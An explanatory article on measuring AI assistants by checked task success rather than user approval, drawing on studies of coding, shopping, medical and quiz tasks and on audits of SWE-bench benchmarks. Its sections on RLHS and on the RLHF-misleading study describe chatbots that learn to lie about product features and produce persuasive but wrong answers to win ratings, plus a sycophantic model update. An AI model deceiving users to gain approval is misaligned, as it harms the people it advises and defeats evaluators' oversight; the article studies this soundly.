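# Objective task success as a measure of benefit from AI assistance

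## What it means to measure benefit by task success

Objective task success is a way of judging an AI assistant by the results of its help. A person does a task with the assistant, and the result is then checked by a procedure that anyone could repeat. For example, the check might be whether code passes its tests, an exam answer matches the key, or an order appears in a shop's database. The usual, easier alternative is to ask people whether the assistant helped.

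Suppose a programmer has a function that returns wrong totals for some inputs. She asks an AI chat assistant to fix it and gets a new version with a clear explanation. She finds it convincing and clicks the thumbs-up, but the next morning the function fails on the same inputs. Such failures are less common than they used to be, but they still occur. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) covers 3,643 reviews in which a language model correctly identified a faulty program and proposed a repair. The repair passed the tests in 93.1% of these reviews, and in 85.1% of those from the two collections with the strongest tests.

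The thumbs-up is an instance of *approval*, a rating that the user or an outside evaluator gives the help before anyone knows its consequences. *Realised benefit* is how much better off the user ends up with the assistance than without it. For this programmer it is zero, or slightly negative if the convincing answer ended a search that would have found the bug. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training assistants from human feedback, attributes the difference between approval and benefit to timing. An answer's usefulness depends on what happens after the user acts on it, so a rating at the end of the chat is a forecast. Such forecasts can mislead. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's trust and preference did not predict their performance.

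### The four parts of a success measure

Measuring realised benefit requires choosing a task, a *success criterion*, a *checker* and a *comparison condition*. The success criterion is the condition a result must meet to count as a success. The checker is the procedure for deciding whether the result meets it, such as a test suite, an answer key or a database comparison. The comparison condition shows what the same kind of user achieves without the AI, or with the help they would otherwise have had.

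*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made all four explicit in an experiment with 243 programmers, most of them students. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many tasks as they could from a pool of 17 short coding problems. Submitted code had to do what the written description asked, and a private set of test cases checked whether it did. For comparison, 39 participants worked in the same editor with no language model, while the rest had either autocomplete suggestions or a chat window.

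A poorly chosen task can make the measurement misleading. Researchers who study AI explanations had often asked participants to predict what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues compared this task with one in which participants made their own decisions with the AI's help. One group predicted the AI's judgment of the fat content of a plate of food, and another group judged the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's advice. Results from the first task did not predict results from the second, plausibly because people have to study the AI's explanation to guess its answer but can skip the explanation when making their own decision.

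The comparison condition is the easiest of the four to forget, and it can reverse a conclusion. The code-review study also examined the repairs that models proposed when they wrongly flagged programs an audit had labelled correct. Of these 406 edits, 335 (82.5%) passed the tests. Leaving the programs alone would have been better because they already worked, even though the pass rate looks respectable by itself.

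Deciding what counts as "without the AI" is partly a matter of judgement. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues told their control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a trial of 101 physicians with three arms: conventional resources with AI tools forbidden, a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and any resource the physician chose, including AI. Physicians did better in both arms that allowed AI than with conventional resources. A hospital whose doctors already consult chatbots on their own would learn more from comparing those two arms with each other.

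### Benefit as a difference

Once the four parts are in place, realised benefit is the difference between two averages:

$$B = \bar{V}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{V}_{\text{without AI}}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the outcome to the user, and the bar means an average over everyone in that condition. $V$ can be graded. In simulations of shoppers taking advice from a chatbot, Liang and colleagues gave a value of 0 to buying nothing and −1 to buying a product that lacked the feature the shopper required. The value of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. A bad purchase therefore scores lower than no purchase, whereas a success-or-failure measure would count both as failures.

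Many studies use something coarser. They give a success the value 1 and a failure the value 0. The average value is then just the fraction of users who succeed, and the formula becomes a difference in success rates:

$$B = p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{without AI}}$$

Say 100 users attempt a task with an assistant and 70 succeed, while 60 of 100 similar users succeed without it. The benefit is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. For every ten people who get the assistant, one more succeeds. The benefit is not 70%, because sixty successes in a hundred were there to be had with no assistant at all, and crediting it with all seventy overstates its contribution sevenfold. (A vendor might prefer to say that the assistant raises success by 17%, which is 10 divided by 60. That is correct arithmetic, but it is a relative increase, and it looks larger the worse people do on their own.)

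Two groups of 100 are also rather small. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100 + 0.6 \times 0.4/100} \approx 0.067$, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +23 points, and the study could not rule out that the assistant has no effect. With 1,000 users in each group, the same success rates would give an interval of roughly 6 to 14 points.

Mozannar and colleagues compared groups of about 25 to 35 people and found no statistically significant difference in the number of tasks completed under any form of assistance. But programmers without a model averaged 400 seconds per task, and those with GPT-3.5 averaged 78 seconds less. Whether the experiment shows a benefit therefore depends on whether $V$ counts finished tasks or minutes. The researchers suspect that 35 minutes was too short for the time saved to lead to extra tasks.

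The ten points in the example are also a net figure. The assistant could have rescued ten users who would have failed and harmed nobody, or rescued 25 and misled 15 who would have been right. Telling these cases apart requires testing the same person on the same problem before and after they get help. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with part of its sample, who answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then with a chatbot. With the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

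In most studies, each person works either with the assistant or without it. Nobody can observe how the assisted users would have done unassisted, so researchers use the unassisted group as an estimate, and they usually make the two groups comparable by assigning people to them randomly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways in which this can still go wrong. For example, members of the control group may use a chatbot without permission, or the developer may update the model partway through the study. The paper's template for reporting a result includes a space for the counterfactual after the words "compared with".

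Some people ignore the assistant they are given, as some physicians did in the NOHARM trial. Grouping those physicians by whether they had used AI produced a wider gap than comparing the arms as assigned. The wider gap is harder to interpret because doctors who choose to use the assistant may differ from those who don't. Comparing the randomized groups measures the benefit of *offering* the assistant, which is often what a buyer needs to know.

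### Solo score, assisted score and gain

People discussing how good an assistant is tend to quote one of three percentages without saying which. The *solo score* is how often the model succeeds working alone, as on a benchmark. The *assisted score* is how often people succeed while they have the model available. The *gain*, which is the only one of the three that measures benefit, is the assisted score minus the success rate in the comparison condition.

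Chang and colleagues collected all three on the same 396 questions, which they took from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models. These are their results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with participants who could consult it straight away:

| Subject | Model alone | People alone | People with the model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 78% | 92% | 14 |
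| High-school maths | 85% | 41% | 70% | 29 |
| College maths | 73% | 28% | 52% | 24 |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 55% | 84% | 29 |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 73% | 79% | 6 |

In high-school maths, 85%, 70% and 29 points all describe the same model on the same questions. Elementary maths has the highest solo and assisted scores but one of the smaller gains, because most people could already do the sums. College maths has the lowest assisted score but a gain of 24 points. The 6-point gain in moral scenarios is within the noise. Across individual questions, the model's solo accuracy correlated only weakly (0.26) with how much people improved.

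The drop from 85% to 70% came largely from how users asked their questions. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a GPT-4o user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that the model, working alone, had got right in all 50 trials. The model had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Often the user had asked a related but different question, or had left out information the problem needed. The solo score also depends on the answer format. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter instead of working through the problem in free text, its score on high-school maths dropped to about 50%, well below what people achieved with its help.

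*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed these data with a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty and each person's ability. People alone averaged 55.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored only 39% alone, yet people gained 16 points from using it, compared with 24 points from GPT-4o. The 32-point gap between the two models' solo scores shrank to about six points when people used them. Anyone choosing between the models on benchmark results would have badly overestimated how much the choice mattered to users.

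A model's score when working alone can also overstate how much it helps people. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and reports that all of them passed most tasks under ordinary conditions but lost between 20 and 47 points when a teammate created a problem. The teammates were also language models, so this is indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that stronger models have not closed the gap between solo and joint performance.

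*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses the term *human augmentation* when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and the stricter term *human-AI synergy* when the pair also does better than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a running meta-analysis that included 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI.

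The right comparison depends on what the user could realistically have done instead. If they would otherwise have done the job unaided, the benefit is augmentation, meaning the improvement over what they would have achieved alone. A user who could have handed the whole job to the AI may have made the result worse by taking part.

### Ground truth and its two assumptions

Researchers often call the outcomes recorded by a checker *ground truth*, because they do not depend on the user's impression. Code that fails its tests fails them however the programmer feels about it. In the shopping simulation by Liang and colleagues, the ground truth was a table of product features that the chatbot could read and the shopper could not. If the chatbot wrongly said a product had an 8K screen, the shopper might well give it a higher rating, but the purchase still scored −1.

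Ground truth can still depend on human judgement. Bean and colleagues had three doctors agree on the right course of action for each medical scenario, and four other doctors list the relevant conditions. Before scoring anyone, Chang and colleagues dropped exam questions that failed a review for errors.

Treating a checker's verdict as realised benefit requires two assumptions. The first is that the checker correctly detects whether a result meets the criterion. A checker can pass a result that does not do what the user wanted (a *false accept*) or fail one that does (a *false reject*). For example, some problems in MBPP, a popular collection of programming exercises, have only three test assertions, so wrong code can pass.

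The other assumption is that the criterion measures what the user wanted. Psychological testing calls this *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it intends to measure. Random assignment, a large sample and a flawless checker do not ensure it. According to the guidelines for randomised trials, a well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question". A student who wants to learn algebra and gets every homework problem right with a chatbot's help has met the criterion of correct answers, but may still be unable to solve an equation without it.

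## Experiments that compare users' approval with actual success

To learn how well approval tracks benefit, researchers mostly collect ratings and checked outcomes for the same interactions, then see whether the two are correlated. The rating might be a thumbs-up, a score out of seven, or a choice of one assistant over another.

The results fit in a small table. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon, had three people rate 150 transcripts of customer-service conversations in which language models played both the agent and the customer. The raters did not know whether the agent had done what the customer wanted. An automatic check settled that, mostly by inspecting the database afterwards. These counts follow from the rates in the paper:

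| Raters' verdict | Task succeeded | Task failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying (5 or more out of 7) | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Less than satisfying | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

The first two rows need to be compared, because the 57.5% alone doesn't show whether a good rating was a sign of success. If the less satisfying conversations had failed 90% of the time, a good rating would have been a fairly strong sign. In this study it was no sign at all, but with only 40 satisfying conversations, the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 73%, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The raters were also onlookers, so they had no orders of their own that could go wrong.

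Bodhwani and colleagues then had language models judge a larger pool of conversations, 40% of which had failed. One judge saw the agent's actions and the customer's goal, and scored whether the agent had resolved the problem. Of the conversations it scored as resolved, 20% had failed. Another judge saw only the dialogue and scored how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it rated favorably, 33% had failed. The researchers attribute the difference to access to evidence, which is plausible, but the judges also answered different questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the question.

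### A shop with a hidden product table

Liang and colleagues went further by putting a value on each outcome. They built a simulated shop in which every scenario offers three products from one category, such as televisions or laptops. Only the chatbot can see the table of product features, so the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper has a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The value of the visit, which the paper calls true utility ($U$), is 0 for no purchase, −1 for an unsuitable one, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

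Suppose television A costs $600 and lacks 8K, while B and C have it and cost $1,200 and $1,600. Buying B scores 1, buying C scores 0.75, buying nothing scores 0, and buying A scores −1. The order is hard to dispute, but the exact numbers are a bit arbitrary, since a $50 mistake and a $5,000 mistake both score −1.

Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, in this shop. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A larger language model played both the shopper and the evaluator. As training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell, eventually below zero. The chatbot had learned to tell shoppers that products had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction also rose as utility fell in restaurant recommendation and course advising.

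In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the simulated shopper decides, such as the shopper discovering that the new television lacks 8K. The evaluator compares the two interactions only after this simulation.

The researchers recruited 200 participants online and randomly assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price, or make a decision, and the chatbot gave prepared answers. Participants then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

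| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows the approval ratings that a company would normally collect. The two chatbots' ratings differ by 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, so there is no detectable difference. Their utility scores differ by 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.11. A product team comparing satisfaction scores would have judged the chatbots equal and might have shipped the first because its score was slightly higher. But on average, that chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing, which scores 0.

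Participants' first ratings correlated with true utility when they used the chatbot trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. A satisfaction survey that works well for an honest assistant may therefore be uninformative about a misleading one, and a developer cannot tell from the survey results alone which kind of assistant it has.

The shop is a favourable setting for hindsight, because buyers notice a missing feature as soon as they open the box. Participants were also assigned the requirement they shopped for, and they used small models that are now old. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further evidence that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth, but this evidence comes from the models that Liang and colleagues had fine-tuned, so it isn't an independent replication.

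### Why a later rating removes the incentive

A shopper's rating at the end of the chat is a forecast, and it rests on a belief that the conversation has shaped. If $s$ is the true state of the world and $z$ is her state of mind after the chat, her rating reflects the value she expects:

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)]$$

Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is her belief about the world. The chatbot can raise this number by helping her choose a better television. It can also raise it by making her think better of a bad one, and training on immediate ratings rewards both equally. A rating given after the outcome reflects something else:

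$$V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $P$ describes how things turn out, either in reality or in a simulation that does not take the chatbot's word for anything. The chatbot still influences what she buys. But talking up a product no longer changes how good the product turns out to be, so the way to a higher rating runs through a better purchase.

Take a shop in which no television has 8K. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper leaves with nothing and rates it 3. A dishonest one sells her a television and gets a 5. Training on those ratings favours the lie. If both shoppers give their ratings a week later, the honest chatbot still gets its 3 and the dishonest one might get a 1. (The ratings in this example are invented.)

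This works even if the simulation is inaccurate. If it wrongly predicts that a television will have poor sound, training becomes noisier, but the chatbot still gains nothing by lying about the sound. However, the method only discourages lies about things the rater eventually finds out. If the simulation reveals the television's resolution but not that it breaks after a year, the chatbot can still get a higher rating by exaggerating its durability. The rater also remembers the conversation, so a pleasant manner can still raise the rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation than theirs.

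### A disputed result about training on approval

A few months before RLHS, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar divergence on tasks with an answer key. In the first task, a model read a long story, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers determined correctness with an average of 34 tests per problem.

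The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, these were two reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

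| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns give what the paper calls the false positive rate, and its headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage points (65.1 minus 41.0, and 47.9 minus 29.6). In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong answers both times. They spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and their more tangled structure made them harder to read. When answering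 questions, the model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from ordinary. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the code cut them to 482 before passing them to the model. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the questions could still be answered from the remaining text, it judged that 86–88% could not. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but has very little opportunity to learn to be correct. When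 the critics reran the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

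Chandna and colleagues also cut the text again while keeping the new model. Accuracy then stayed near chance, so the missing text does explain why the model learned so little. But the combination of rising reward and falling accuracy, which they had reproduced in the original setup, did not return, so the change of model or prompting must also have mattered. They write in their summary that the effect was entirely due to the missing information, which is more than this run supports.

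The critics did not repeat the human study, correct the experiment with the task-specific reward model, or run a corrected version of the programming experiment, partly because each run occupied eight large GPUs for about three days. They did find that the programming code cut off the ends of roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Both limits are reasons to doubt the programming result, but nobody has shown that it disappears without them. Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. The critics point out that the paper never mentions this.

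The critics are right on the main point, that the question-answering experiment is poor evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. The one corrected run points the other way. The human measurements still support a narrower conclusion. With the passage in front of them, evaluators approved many more wrong answers from one model than from the other. Whatever made that model so persuasive, approval rose while accuracy against the answer key barely improved.

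Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for users' approval can produce misleading models, and say this has happened in deployed products. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

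### Choosing between assistants by preference

Approval can also mislead people who use it only to choose between assistants, not to train them. Bo and colleagues had 24 students new to machine learning repair two faulty training scripts, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot agreed with any misconceptions the student expressed, and the other corrected them. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The sample was large enough to detect the difference in performance, but it is too small to establish that the ratings were equal.

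In the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred the design that protected them less from the AI's errors. The simulated AI explained its advice about a plate's fat content either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four photographs of similar plates. Most of the 65 participants who saw both preferred the list (63%), trusted it more (65%) and found it more helpful (68%). Overall accuracy was about the same with either, but when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the list. The photographs could make the AI's mistake fairly obvious, for example by showing sweet potato fries next to a plate of churros.

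Approval matched success in another comparison from the same experiment. Participants who got either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who got only its advice, and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). A designer who followed their ratings would have added explanations, which helped, but then chosen the less protective kind. The preference for that kind wasn't very stable. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while doing the task, eight preferred the photographs.

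The programming experiment by Mozannar and colleagues included two sizes of CodeLlama, a coding model from Meta. Compared with programmers who had no model, those with the larger version finished tasks 64 seconds faster on average, while those with the smaller version were 10 seconds slower. But programmers rated the larger version less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2 for the smaller, and accepted a smaller share of its autocomplete suggestions (5% compared with 9%).

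Participants' comments suggest why. The larger model's chat version took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as the others, and its autocomplete suggestions often ignored the surrounding code. A ten-second wait is easier to notice than a minute saved over a whole task. The paper's general conclusion that preferences do not correlate with performance goes further than its evidence, which comes largely from this one model. Neither the 64-second difference nor the difference in acceptance was statistically significant. GPT-3.5, which saved the most time, also got better ratings than both versions of CodeLlama.

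Users' satisfaction sometimes reflects the time an AI tool saves them but not the errors it leads them to make. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine and others a search tool built on GPT-3.5. Those with the language model finished faster and were more satisfied, and they chose about as accurately as the others on questions where its information was reliable. For the last question, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, and many users followed it to the wrong choice. Users' satisfaction did not reveal this risk. Because the researchers chose the last question for its error, the experiment cannot show how often such errors would occur in normal use.

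### When average ratings do agree with success

Some results seem to contradict these findings by showing that satisfaction rises with success. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared voice assistants on tasks where a program could count the completed steps. Across models, task progress and users' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.87, which the paper calls moderate but is strong by most standards. A few models of similar quality ranked in a different order on the two measures. For example, one built on GPT-4o-mini completed 64.1% of the steps and scored 4.27 out of 6 for satisfaction, while one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.2% and scored 4.43.

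The high correlation is between averages, with one point for each model, so ratings can still be a poor guide to whether individual conversations succeeded. Suppose model A completes 70% of its tasks and gets an average rating of 5, while model B completes 30% and gets 3. Suppose also that, within each model, users whose task failed are just as happy as those whose task succeeded. The average ratings rank the two models correctly, but if we already know which model a user had, the user's rating doesn't help us predict whether their task succeeded.

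Averages are also most reliable when the models' success rates are far apart, as they were for the voice assistants, which completed between 30% and 68% of steps. The automatic judge in *GAUGE* that could see the agents' actions ranked 25 agents in nearly the order of their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten points, however, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Developers deciding whether to release a new version are usually comparing close candidates, so the 31% error rate matters more to them than the correlation.

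*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found that differences in users' satisfaction with coding agents did not always match differences in the agents' scores on seven benchmarks. This is limited evidence against relying on users' approval, because the benchmarks measure how well an agent performs alone, and users might well have been right about which agent helped them more.

### Deciding which of the two is wrong

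When a user's approval conflicts with a checker's result, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose a programmer approves a function that then fails a test because the test requires error-message wording that nobody asked for. The programmer was right, and the checker produced a false reject. A checker's result can show that approval was misleading only if there is separate reason to trust the checker.

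Of these experiments, the RLHS shop has the most objective measure of success. Its researchers wrote the product table, so they know for certain whether a television has 8K. The story questions used by Wen and colleagues come close, because three to five people agreed on the answers without a time limit. Their programming result depends on test suites, which can be flawed. *GAUGE* checks its airline tasks entirely mechanically but uses a language model to score part of some retail tasks.

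*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) has one of the most striking results of these experiments, but its evidence is among the weakest. In the study, 162 people each used one of six models to generate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. Some had been told that their model was better or worse than it was. Participants' performance on the tasks did not predict how their impression of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations and how much their confidence in working with it had grown both predicted that change well.

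GPT-5 scored how well participants did. Its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, and the human raters agreed with one another no better, perhaps because people differ over how funny an acronym is. Noise in a score weakens every correlation computed from it, so people's impressions may have responded to quality more than the analysis could detect. Still, the scores rose with the model's capability, so they weren't pure noise. Another finding by Morabito and colleagues is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the scores. They assigned descriptions of the models at random, and people who were told that their model was better than it was rated it higher before using it.

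In everyday use, there is often no independent check on whether the AI's help succeeded. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations with what it calls disempowerment potential, meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs or displace the user's own judgement. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term, as one would expect if their approval were misleading. But the ratings included no record of what users did afterwards, so the data cannot show how many ended up worse off and how many received help they were right to like.

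## Code that passes its tests

Independent checks are easiest to find in software, because programmers already write *tests* for it. A test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Mozannar and colleagues used tests to grade short coding exercises. Professional programmers spend more of their time changing large programs that other people wrote, and benchmarks for this work use tests from real projects.

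### How a repository test decides success

Programmers keep a project's code in a *repository*. When users find a bug, they describe it in an *issue*. A contributor then submits a *patch* (a set of changes to the code) and usually adds tests for the new behaviour. The project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge the patch into the official version.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, reuses this history. Each problem pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the patch that resolved it. One problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library with a function called `nthroot_mod` that solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. It looks for whole numbers whose $n$th power leaves the same remainder as $a$ on division by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function left it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer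 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which for this problem goes as follows:

1. The evaluators restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
2. The model receives the code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and writes a patch.
3. The evaluators apply the patch and run the hidden tests for the fix. These tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. For example, a test could ask for the solutions of $x^5 \equiv 289 \pmod{17}$ and check that 0 is among them.
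4. They also run *regression tests*, which passed before the fix and must still pass. These catch patches that cure one problem by causing another.
5. The patch succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

The hidden tests have to fail at the start because otherwise a patch that changed nothing could pass. The issue text is the only statement of the success criterion that the model gets, and the two sets of tests are the checker. The tests may not match the issue, because a user wrote the issue before any fix existed and a contributor wrote the tests with one particular fix in mind.

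A pass rate on SWE-bench also measures how well a model does alone, not how much it helps a programmer. But any fault in the tests would also affect an experiment that used them to compare programmers with and without the assistant.

### OpenAI's two audits

The original SWE-bench contained many unfair problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

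They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In one such problem, the task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it takes account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error.

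In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the problem description didn't mention. The SymPy problem is one of these. The original patch fixed three issues, and its tests check all three, but the model is given only the issue about the missing zero. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model had struggled with. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not far above the record at the time.

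But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems, which the company had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

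Within eight months, frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks inside their repositories, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

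The audit sorted the flaws into four main kinds:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests insist on details that the prompt does not specify | False reject |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | False reject |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Mostly false reject |
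| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | False accept |

"Overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompt" are new names for what the earlier audit called narrow and wide tests. Misleading prompts are harder to classify. A model that does exactly what such a prompt asks will fail the tests. That failure is a false reject if the prompt defines what the user wanted. If the prompt misdescribes what the user wanted, the tests correctly reject the patch, though the model is hardly at fault.

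The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. These were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Even the higher figure may be too low, because an incomplete patch that passes looks like any other success and, unlike a correct patch that fails, gives no one a reason to investigate.

The best pass rate was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must have come from tasks that OpenAI judged broken. Some of those passes were probably incomplete patches that weak tests let through. Others may have been correct patches for which the model guessed or remembered details that the task left unstated. Assuming that models fail every broken task therefore would not correct the score.

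### What maintainers would merge

Most of the flaws OpenAI found cause good code to fail. A study published in March 2026 looked mainly for the opposite error, bad code that passes. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, and said whether they would merge them. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and the researchers counted all the others as rejected. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The researchers also told them not to object to missing tests, which helped the models.

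Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so the researchers also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%.

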